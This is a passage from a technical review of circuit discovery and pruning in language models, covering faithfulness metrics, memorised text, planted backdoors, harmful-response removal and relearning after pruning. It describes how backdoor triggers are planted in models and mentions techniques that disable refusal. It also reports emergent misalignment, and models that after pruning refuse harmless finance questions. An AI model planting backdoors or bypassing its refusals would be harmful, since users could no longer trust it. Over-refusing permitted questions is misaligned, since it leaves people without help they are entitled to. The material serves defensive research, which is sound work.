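| ACDC | 100% | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

ACDC's circuit did no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues argue that the usual test is too lenient because it replaces an edge's values with those from a contrasting prompt, which still carry most of the original information. On this task, an edge's values on the two prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, compared with 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence.

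That similarity isn't necessarily a flaw, because a contrasting prompt is supposed to change only what determines the answer, which may be a small part of what an edge carries. ACDC looked for the edges that distinguish one name from the other while the rest of the model's activity stayed roughly normal. Yu and colleagues found that those edges can't do the whole task alone, but ACDC may still have found the parts that determine which name the model gives.

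The ranking of methods can also depend on how success is measured. Haider and colleagues report three measures for circuits that perform indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They replace the activations of parts outside the circuit with zeros for DiscoGP and with activations from a contrasting prompt for the other methods.

| Method | KL divergence | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
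| Edge attribution patching | 2.447 | −0.181 | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 0.169 | 3.618 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 6.687 | 8.750 | 93.1% |
| Node pruning | 0.466 | 5.012 | 95.8% |

Edge Pruning has the best KL divergence and node pruning the highest accuracy. DiscoGP has the largest logit difference but the worst KL divergence. Raising the logit difference above the model's own, which averaged 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' prompts, doesn't make a circuit more faithful. Yu and colleagues prefer accuracy because a circuit for one task shouldn't have to reproduce the model's probabilities for every irrelevant word. But a circuit can have perfect accuracy even if it reaches the right answers in a different way from the model.

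Miller, Chughtai and Saunders similarly found in 2024 that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method could greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness score. The score therefore depends on the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, so researchers should report how they obtained it.

The 2025 benchmark MIB reduces this problem by testing every method on the same models and tasks. It measures faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single size. One of its scores rewards circuits that perform the task well, while another penalises any difference from the full model's performance, even an improvement. Attribution methods and learned masks did best. Entrants in a competition based on MIB later that year improved on those results, partly by combining several methods.

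Penalising circuits that outperform the model makes sense, because a mask search can add ability. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to the speech model wav2vec 2.0. With a trained classifier on top, the full model identified which of 15 vowels a speaker had said with 55.3% accuracy. The DiscoGP circuit reached 85.6%. A mask on a version of the model with random weights also beat the full trained model, at 74.3%.

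Wei and colleagues are probably right to treat the gap between 74.3% and 85.6% as evidence that the circuits reflect what the model had learned. However, the random network results show that learning the mask can account for most of the performance. A circuit that scores 30 percentage points higher than the full model also does not describe that model faithfully.

Weight masks allow much more of this than edge masks. By the counting argument used earlier for supermasks, a mask that keeps 2.03% of GPT-2 small's edges can hold at most about 5,000 bits of information about the task. A mask that keeps 1.79% of the roughly 85 million weights in the model's heads and MLP layers can hold up to about 11 million bits. DiscoGP's near-perfect accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a circuit in the original model than the same accuracy from an edge mask alone.

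### What the searches cost

Haider and colleagues give these costs for GPT-2 small:

| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Node pruning | 5.8 minutes | 6.3 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 49 minutes | 17.6 GB |

The times for edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues reported, so they may have been measured on different hardware from the other times. Edge attribution patching used so much memory because it loaded all the prompts at once, and smaller batches would use less.

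With a few hundred prompts, edge attribution patching is by far the fastest method, but its circuits are the least faithful. With 100,000 prompts, it loses its speed advantage because it has to process every prompt, whereas Edge Pruning runs a fixed number of training steps. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using a fast method to narrow the search, then pruning what remains.

Searching by edges takes much more computing resources in large models. The CodeLlama-13B search needed 32 H100 GPUs. DiscoGP's memory use rises steeply with the number of heads and layers, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of each. Wei and colleagues saved memory by leaving many of these edges out of the search. For vowels in HuBERT, another speech model, a moderate version of this restriction lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 84.5%, and the most extreme version lowered it to 42.2%.

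### Planted sentences

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built a test with a known answer inside real language models. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model memorised the sentence. They then tested whether each search method could identify those neurons.

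They compared five methods:

- **Hard Concrete** learns a mask with the gates described earlier, keeping as few neurons as possible while the model can still produce the sentence.
- **Slimming** also comes from pruning and learns a mask, but its values can stay between 0 and 1.
- **Zero-Out** removes each neuron in turn and measures the damage.
- **Integrated gradients** uses the average slope described earlier, starting from activations of zero.
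- **Activations** multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector, much as Wanda multiplies weights by inputs.

The table shows the percentage of the planted neurons each method found when the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select 0.1% of the neurons in each layer.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
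|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | Too slow to run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two learned masks did best, and they beat integrated gradients by a statistically significant margin in 47 of 48 comparisons across all settings. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because a mask search evaluates many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. They describe Activations as the weakest method overall, but it beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models here.

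A high score shows that a method can find where training stored a sentence when training could change only a few neurons. Ordinary training can spread a memory across many neurons that also serve other purposes. Some of the planted neurons may contribute little to the memory, which would make perfect recall impossible.

### Deleting memorised text

The second benchmark used passages that the models had memorised during ordinary training, such as poems, licence terms and contact details. It included 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, a Pythia model could reproduce the next 48 almost word for word.

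Chang and colleagues set the neurons each method identified to zero, in every layer except the first. They then measured how many percentage points the model's accuracy at predicting tokens fell, both on the target passage and on the other memorised passages. These are the results for Pythia 6.9B, with the time each method needed per passage.

| Method | Target, 0.1% removed | Others, 0.1% removed | Target, 0.5% removed | Others, 0.5% removed | Search time |
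|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −29.2 | −3.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 | 1 minute |
| Slimming | −24.1 | −4.2 | −48.7 | −11.3 | 12 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | −16.9 | −2.3 | −32.3 | −4.9 | 43 minutes |
| Activations | −11.5 | −2.5 | −26.8 | −8.1 | 0.3 seconds |
| Random choice | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | None |

Hard Concrete was again best at erasing the target passage, but it also did the most damage to other passages when it removed 0.5% of the neurons. Removing one passage this way lowered the model's scores on about 500 others by an average of 14.7 percentage points. Perplexity on general text rose by only 0.52, from about 15.2, so a test on ordinary text would not have revealed most of this damage.

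Integrated gradients looks more precise mainly because it erases less. Hard Concrete with 0.1% of the neurons and integrated gradients with 0.5% did similar damage to the target passage (−29.2 and −32.3 points) and to other passages (−3.8 and −4.9). In Pythia 2.8B, the same comparison favours integrated gradients, which did less damage to other passages (−2.1 points, compared with −3.7 for Hard Concrete). So learned masks such as Hard Concrete are better at finding neurons that matter to a passage, but not clearly better at finding neurons that matter only to that passage.

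In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also harmed other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. For the same total number of neurons, spreading the removals across layers erased the target more effectively than concentrating them in any single layer, except for an early layer where removal also badly damaged other passages.

Chang and colleagues tested only MLP neurons and only zero ablation, so attention heads or single weights might allow a cleaner separation. They leave open whether better search methods would solve the problem. If a model uses the same neurons to store several related passages, no search will find a set of neurons whose removal would delete just one.

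## Removal experiments: pruning a behaviour out of a trained model

Chang and colleagues chose which neurons to delete by looking only at the passage they wanted to erase, and the deletions damaged hundreds of other passages. Most later removal methods also measure what the model should keep. They have worked fairly well on behaviours such as planted backdoors and harmful responses, but badly on others such as factual recall.

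### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, an image classifier might label any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Backdoors are convenient for testing removal because researchers who plant one know exactly which behaviour should disappear.

The first pruning defences against backdoors were for image classifiers. In 2018 Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning, which runs clean images through the network, deletes the neurons that respond least, and then trains the network a little more on clean images. The deletion step assumes that the backdoor uses separate neurons that are inactive without the trigger. An attacker who expects pruning can defeat that step by training the backdoor into neurons that clean images also use, so the method includes further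 training. In 2021 Wu and Wang proposed adversarial neuron pruning. They slightly changed each neuron's weights in the direction that most worsened performance on clean images, and found that backdoored networks then tended to give the attacker's chosen answer even without the trigger. They pruned the neurons most sensitive to these changes. Like fine-pruning, this method does not require knowing the trigger.

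In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024), Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues planted backdoors in small language models. They trained some four-layer models on number sequences and others on Wikipedia text. In a few training sequences, they followed a trigger with one token repeated to the end. They then compared further training with eleven ways of deleting neurons or weights, including the five that Chang and colleagues had tested. The table shows some of their results. The backdoor columns show how often the trigger still worked.

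| Method | Backdoor, number model | Accuracy, number model | Backdoor, text model | Perplexity, text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.5% | 97.0% | 100% | 63.2 |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 0.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 63.0 |
| Activations (neurons) | 0% | 96.4% | 100% | 63.2 |
| Second-order score (weights) | 49.1% | 76.1% | 100% | 63.1 |
| Subnet (weights) | 1.1% | 61.6% | 96.8% | 109.8 |
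| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 0% | 96.8% | 0% | 71.9 |
| Further training on clean data | 5.2% | 97.0% | 0% | 57.6 |

Several methods removed the backdoor from the number model with little damage. In the text model, only BalancedSubnet removed it, and the other ten methods left the trigger working at least 93% of the time. The neuron methods also hardly changed the text model's perplexity, so the neurons they deleted probably had little effect on any of the model's behaviour.

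Further training on clean text also removed the backdoor, and it lowered perplexity instead of raising it. Sakarvadia and colleagues reject it as too slow because it took about an hour, compared with 15 minutes for BalancedSubnet. But BalancedSubnet learns its mask from backdoored sequences, so it only helps someone who already knows the trigger. These experiments therefore don't show that pruning can remove an unknown backdoor from a language model, which is what a defender usually needs to do.

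### Scoring on two datasets

Subnet and BalancedSubnet both learn a mask over individual weights, using the straight-through gradients described earlier. Subnet searches for the weights that produce the unwanted text. BalancedSubnet also uses a second dataset, of ordinary text, to penalize choosing weights that the model needs for that text too. The second dataset accounts for the difference between the two methods' results.

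Most removal methods now work this way. They score each part on examples of the target behaviour, score it again on data to be preserved, and remove the parts that are high on the first score and low on the second. There are several ways to combine the two scores, and they can disagree, as with these three parts:

| Part | Importance to the target | Importance to everything else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
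| P | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Q | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |

Ranking by ratio removes R first, although R hardly affects the target. Another rule selects the parts most important to the target, P and Q, but spares any that are also among the most important to everything else, so it removes only Q. The target may survive through P under either rule, because the first leaves P until last and the second never removes it. Learned masks handle parts that back each other up better, but no rule can remove P without harming other behaviours.

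### Deleting the neurons for writing code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used the ratio rule on neurons:

score = importance on the data to forget / (importance on the data to keep + *ε*)

A neuron's importance is the average size of its activation, and the small number *ε* prevents division by zero. The researchers deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each step, partly to catch backup neurons that become active once others are deleted.

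The pruning mainly targeted the ability to predict computer code, while trying to preserve performance on a general collection of text with most of the code filtered out. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. So the ability to predict code is partly separable from the ability to predict other text, but removing most of it also considerably reduced accuracy on general text.

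The results varied by type of unit. The next table shows, for each type, the largest gap in percentage points between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text. Attention neurons are single dimensions within an attention head.

| Model | Removing MLP neurons | Removing attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
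| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Removing whole attention heads gave worse results than removing either kind of neuron. Related abilities were also harder to separate. For example, Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. In image classifiers, by contrast, recognising birds separated well from recognising everything else.

Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make behaviours harder to separate, because it encourages redundancy. Instead, behaviours were hardest to separate in Pythia, the only one of these language models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but the model families also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

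The same method reduced toxic text with much less damage to general performance. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons cut the share of toxic comments among 1,000 samples from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, the share fell from 1.5% to zero, a change of only about 15 comments. Hatefi and colleagues also targeted toxic output in 2025, choosing what to delete with relevance scores, which divide a model's output among its parts, layer by layer.

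### Masks against memorised text

Sakarvadia and colleagues also tried their methods on passages, collected by Chang and colleagues, that the Pythia models had memorised in ordinary training. This time they aimed to erase all the passages at once.

| Method | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 53.5% | 21.98 | 89.3% | 19.46 |
| Hard Concrete (neurons) | 8.7% | 31.75 | 13.7% | 26.98 |
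| Activations (neurons) | 8.9% | 27.90 | 7.1% | 25.53 |
| Subnet (weights) | 9.9% | 30.08 | 3.2% | 29.41 |
| BalancedSubnet (weights) | 9.1% | 23.02 | 6.5% | 22.73 |

In the smaller model, Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed about the same amount of memorised text. Subnet raised perplexity by 8.1, while BalancedSubnet's use of a second dataset kept the increase to 1.0.

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that deleting single weights removes memorised text better than deleting neurons. Deleting single weights did remove more of the text, but Subnet, one of the methods that does this, damaged the larger model more than either neuron method shown here. The advantage of deleting single weights seems to depend on scoring them against text worth keeping.

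### Removing the flat directions

A list of passages to forget is often incomplete. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text without such a list. They used the curvature of the loss, which Optimal Brain Damage had used to help choose which weights to prune.

Earlier work had found that the loss curves sharply around a memorised example, because a small change to the weights ruins the exact recall. But each memorised example depends on its own directions in weight space. If 1,000 passages each have a curvature of 100 along a direction that no other passage uses, the average curvature along each of those directions is only 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1. Averaged over many passages, the loss is therefore flatter along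 the directions used for memorisation than along those used for shared skills.

To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through OLMo-2 7B. For each MLP weight matrix *W*, they recorded the activations entering it and the gradients at its output, and found the main directions of each. An approximation called K-FAC then gives the curvature for any pair of directions:

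curvature of pair (*i*, *j*) ≈ *λᵢ* · *μⱼ*

Here *λᵢ* and *μⱼ* are the strengths of gradient direction *i* and activation direction *j*. They rewrote *W* as a table of coefficients *Cᵢⱼ*, one for each pair of directions, and kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature. They set the other coefficients to zero and converted the result back into ordinary weights. This prunes in a rotated coordinate system, so it need not set any individual weight to zero.

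In these coordinates, Optimal Brain Damage's saliency would be ½·*λᵢμⱼ*·*Cᵢⱼ²*. Merullo and colleagues leave out the *Cᵢⱼ²* factor, so their method deletes even large coefficients in flat directions, which Optimal Brain Damage might keep.

The researchers edited three late layers and tested the model on memorised training passages and on a separate set of historical quotations. They also tried a simpler method that needs no data and breaks a matrix into directions ranked by strength (their singular values).

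| Method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

BalancedSubnet had been trained to suppress particular passages that did not include the quotations, and most of the quotations survived. The other two methods reduced recitation in general. Curvature did little better than singular values here, but its advantage was clearer in a 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of the quotations survived with curvature and 39.6% with singular values. Merullo and colleagues also used known memorised text to choose which layers to edit, so the curvature method is not entirely label-free.

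An image experiment gives stronger evidence that the edit removed memorisation specifically. The classifier trained on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could only memorise. After the edit, it gave 3.5% of these images their random label, down from 81.6%, and 66.5% their true label, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

In the language model, however, memorised text was not the only thing to go. The edited model kept these shares of its original performance:

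| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Accuracy on facts fell most for rare ones, dropping by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changing for the most common kinds of fact. The results are consistent with the model having memorised its sums, or with it needing narrow, rarely used directions to calculate precisely. Either way, the method removes whatever the model uses rarely, so using it to delete the recitation would also remove some arithmetic ability.

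### Harmful responses

Orgad and colleagues asked whether a model's ability to answer harmful requests, such as requests for malware, depends on weights that contribute little to its other abilities.

The researchers used SNIP's slope formula to score every weight in three models, separately on 412 harmful responses and on 412 harmless instructions with their answers. They kept the sign of the harmful scores to find only weights that support the behaviour, and took the absolute value of the harmless scores to protect any weight with a large effect in either direction. They then deleted the weights that ranked near the top for the harmful responses but not for the harmless ones.

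The deleted weights made up about 0.0005 to 0.001% of each model's parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of its 8 billion weights.

These models normally refuse harmful requests, so a low rate of harmful answers could just mean that they refused more often. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested them with eight published techniques for getting past refusals, including one that disables refusal by deleting a different set of weights. An automated classifier scored the answers from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully harmful). The pruned models scored lower than the unpruned ones in almost every test. When a pruned model could not refuse, it often produced repetitive or meaningless text.

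The size of the effect depends on the test. With refusal disabled, and on requests from the same collection as the scoring data, pruning could lower the three models' scores by 92 to 97% while losing at most 10 percentage points on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. On a separate collection, under the hardest combination of techniques, pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. The two sets of tests used different pruning settings, which may explain part of the gap. Very long prompts also weakened the effect in Llama, where pruning lowered the score by 44% at the greatest length and not at all at one shorter length.

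Pruning weights chosen using only one type of harm also reduced the others. For example, pruning weights chosen using malware requests made the model produce less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues removed any examples that belonged to both categories, so shared examples can't explain this. The weights chosen for different harms also overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the weights chosen for TriviaQA.

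In one control, deleting random sets with the same number of weights in each matrix and nearly the same distribution of weight sizes had almost no effect on harmful responses or anything else. This is a weak test, because almost any random 0.001% of a large model is dispensable. A stricter control kept the chosen weights and deleted the next-ranked group instead. That also reduced harmful responses, but by less, and the gap was larger in the bigger models. The ranking therefore helps identify which weights matter most for harmful responses, though there is no sharp boundary between the chosen set and the weights ranked just below it.

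**Side effects.** The models kept most of their general abilities. Instruction following declined the most. The models also became too cautious about harmless topics close to ones they had learned to refuse. On ordinary questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered over 89% of these questions at length, but the 14B model now apologised in 73% of its responses.

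The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues take this to mean that producing harmful content and understanding it depend on different weights. The separation is not complete, though, because pruning also impaired understanding. The pruned Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and the rating of Qwen2.5-14B's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5.

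### Separability and alignment training

Harmful responses were more separable in some models than in others. OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, has public checkpoints from each stage of training, which let Orgad and colleagues see when the separation appeared. The table shows how much they could reduce harmful responses while lowering the TriviaQA score by at most 10 percentage points.

| Stage of training | Reduction | Reduction with refusal disabled |
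|---|---|---|
| Basic training on text | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Second stage of text training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training to prefer better answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Pruning the model after it was trained on example answers worked mainly by making it refuse more, and the effect shrank when refusal was disabled. Pruning after the next training stage damaged the ability itself. The allowed drop in TriviaQA accuracy was generous, since OLMo-3 answered only 33 to 45% of the questions correctly before pruning. With a limit of 5 points, pruning after the last two stages still gave reductions of 83.1% and 72.8% with refusal disabled.

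Other models fit the same pattern. The reduction was only 39.7% under the same conditions in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Size also matters. In Qwen models, harmful responses were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with significant losses at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training gathers the weights behind harmful responses into a small, separate set. This is plausible because alignment training repeatedly pushes the model to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. But the training stages also differ in their data and amount of training, and nobody has yet varied the safety training alone.

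The weights behind harmful responses are few but spread across layers. Deleting weights in a short run of layers did not give the full effect on these responses, and in the two Qwen models even half the layers were not enough. A search for the right layer would therefore have missed these weights, though a search over single weights could find them. In contrast, deleting weights in only five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal, which supports the idea that refusal works like a gate.

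To test the method, Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove factual recall, using TriviaQA answers as the target. Harmful responses then declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. So the method can't isolate every ability, and the clean results for harmful responses reflect something about those models.

The researchers claim only that the weights are necessary. A model with only those weights would not work, because writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, knowledge and other writing skills. Deleting the weights also did not erase the underlying knowledge, since further training on 30 harmful examples restored much of the model's ability to write harmful answers. However, a second model rated those answers less useful to an attacker than the answers of an unpruned model given the same training.

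The same approach reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Deleting the relevant weights before that training made the wider misbehaviour less common, while the model still learned the narrow task. Deleting the weights for harmful responses had much less effect on the wider misbehaviour, so the two problems seem largely distinct.

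### Does knowing the location help?

The evidence for changing a model at the place where researchers have located a behaviour is surprisingly weak. In 2023 Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that the layers that seemed to store a fact hardly predicted the layers where an edit best changed it. One reason may be that a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, and an edit can override it at any of them. In 2025 Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues tested unlearning (training a model to lose knowledge) confined to selected weights, and found that no one set of weights had to change for it to work.

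In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason, that circuits move during training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on one task while trying to preserve another, training either the 800 weight matrices in the task's circuit, 800 random ones, or the whole model. On arithmetic, training only the circuit was better than training the whole model but not substantially better than training random matrices, so the benefit came from training fewer weights. Using the circuit found after a full round of training did help, but finding it required completing the training it was supposed to guide.

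Attention heads' roles shifted more than those of MLP layers, so Chen and colleagues predicted that location would help more with facts, which they associate with MLPs. They tested this by making a model unlearn either hazardous biology or the ability to continue repeated phrases:

| Trained weights | Biology forgotten | Other ability kept | Repetition forgotten | Other ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
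| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit differs from random choices in the predicted direction, but by only about 2 percentage points for biology and less than 1 for repetition. Two tasks are also too few to establish a general rule about facts and skills.

These studies are compatible with the work on harmful responses because they tested where to train a model, and a model can often learn a change in many places. Deletion involves no training, so a circuit can't move during the process, and deleting the random sets in Orgad and colleagues' experiment had no effect. Knowing the right location for deletion can therefore be no help in choosing where to train.

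MUDMAN, a method from Sondej, Yang and colleagues' *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), brings the two approaches closer together. It uses gradient training to remove the unwanted behaviour, but changes a weight only when the step would also help on the data to be preserved. This applies the two-dataset idea at each training step, so the choice of weights can change as the model does. Results were much worse without this rule. Before settling on it, Sondej and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments, some of which edited the model directly. Almost all suppressed the behaviour at first, but further training usually brought it straight back.

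### Which behaviours come out cleanly

| Behaviour | Parts removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known backdoor in a small text model | Single weights | Gone, with perplexity up 14% |
| Reciting memorised text | Single weights, or directions in weight matrices | Mostly gone, with arithmetic and rare facts damaged in the one study that checked |
| Harmful responses in aligned models | About 0.001% of single weights | Much reduced, with more refusals of harmless requests |
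| Predicting code | MLP neurons | Partly separable from general text |
| Predicting Python | MLP neurons | Less separable from other code |
| Factual recall | Single weights | Not separable |

Few of the model's other behaviours depend on those near the top of the table, and training had also set harmful responses apart. Factual recall is at the other extreme because many tasks use it.

Reasoning, like factual recall, seems hard to isolate. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that the neurons important for reasoning could not be separated from those important in general. It also found no way to locate causal importance in groups of fewer than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out. Scoring neurons by their effect on the final answer was especially misleading, since pruning by that score destroyed the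 models' reasoning while barely changing their perplexity. By the time a model has written out its reasoning, the answer is presumably almost certain, so the slope of the loss on that answer is close to zero. Mozer and Smolensky found the same problem with squared error in 1989.

Removing smaller units has generally been cleaner. For code, removing whole heads worked less well than removing neurons, and the best results for backdoors and harmful responses came from removing single weights. When a neuron serves several behaviours, pruning can remove the few weights that matter to one of them and leave the rest. But using smaller units doesn't guarantee clean removal. Subnet also deleted single weights and did some of the worst damage, and factual recall remained entangled even at that level.

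## Retraining tests: whether the removed behaviour comes back

Most of the removal results so far come from tests run soon after the deletion. Compression researchers usually go on to retrain a pruned network, because a little further training tends to restore much of its lost accuracy. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) found that this recovery hardly depends on which parts are removed. They pruned VGG-16 one layer at a time, removing the same fraction of filters from each layer, and retrained it briefly after each layer and again at the end. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, where the intact network scored 69%.

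| Filters removed | Data for final retraining | Smallest filters removed | Random filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | One tenth | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| 50% | One tenth | 59.3% | 56.9% |
| 75% | One tenth | 43.6% | 41.5% |
| 50% | All | 67.6% | 67.0% |

Removing the smallest filters worked best of the six scoring methods. At 50% pruning, with a tenth of the data, four of the other five did worse than random choice. Random pruning also needed no more retraining than the others. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (Mittal and Bhardwaj, 2018) found a similar recovery in a network that labels regions of an image.

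Scoring filters by their importance to particular classes did no better than random pruning. Mittal and colleagues scored filters for 52 chosen classes, kept the top half, and retrained the network on those classes alone. It reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 82.0% after random pruning.

This helps compression but is a problem for removing behaviours, because if the surviving filters can take over from the missing ones, deleting the parts behind a behaviour won't stop later training from restoring it. However, Mittal and colleagues retrained on labelled examples of the classes they tested, so the network may have learned those classes from scratch, as pruned networks with new random weights can.

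### Where a pruned concept went

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tracked a concept inside language models as the models recovered from pruning. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names than to other words, zeroed the top half and retrained the model on the same task. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for all kinds of name.

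| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Just after | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs, only one fewer than it had originally needed to learn the task. The removal wasn't specific to place names, since its score fell by about 95% for place names and 96% overall. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons did more damage than removing the place-name neurons, so the neurons that responded most to place names were not the ones the task most depended on.

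Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining to find out where the concept had gone. They calculated each layer's share of the high-ranking neurons, adjusting for the number of surviving neurons in each layer. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share fell from 22.1% to 9.0%, while the fourth layer's rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 25.8% to 7.8%, while the fifth layer's rose from 14.5% to 20.7%. In GPT-2, the concept was spread fairly evenly across the layers after retraining.

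Neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to something similar before. For example, one DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs it still responded strongly to those words, but even more strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose.

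The evidence that the concept moved is weaker than the evidence that performance recovered. The ranking is relative, so some neurons always rank near the top, even if none responds much to place names. The DistilGPT2 results are also inconsistent, because the last layer's share before pruning is 25.8% in the main experiment but 7.0% in the random-pruning experiment. That difference is as large as the reported shift.

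### What a fair test needs

Neither study retrained a model that had never learned the task, so neither can distinguish knowledge that survived removal from knowledge learned during retraining. *Position* (2026), which criticises loose use of the term "machine unlearning", uses such a model as its standard, requiring an unlearned model to be equivalent to one trained without the data. If the data also contributed to a useful ability, the unlearned model should lose that ability too. When the method includes pruning, the control model needs to be pruned as well, so *PruneForget* (2026) compares its results with a model trained without the data and then pruned.

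In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built this kind of control at a larger scale. They filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject (about 300 million tokens), whereas safeguards added after training usually failed within several hundred steps. The models could still use the missing information when it appeared in a prompt.

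A fair test also needs a whole recovery curve. The accuracies below are invented:

| Retraining steps | After removal method A | After removal method B | Never learned the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 100 | 85% | 45% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88% | 88% |

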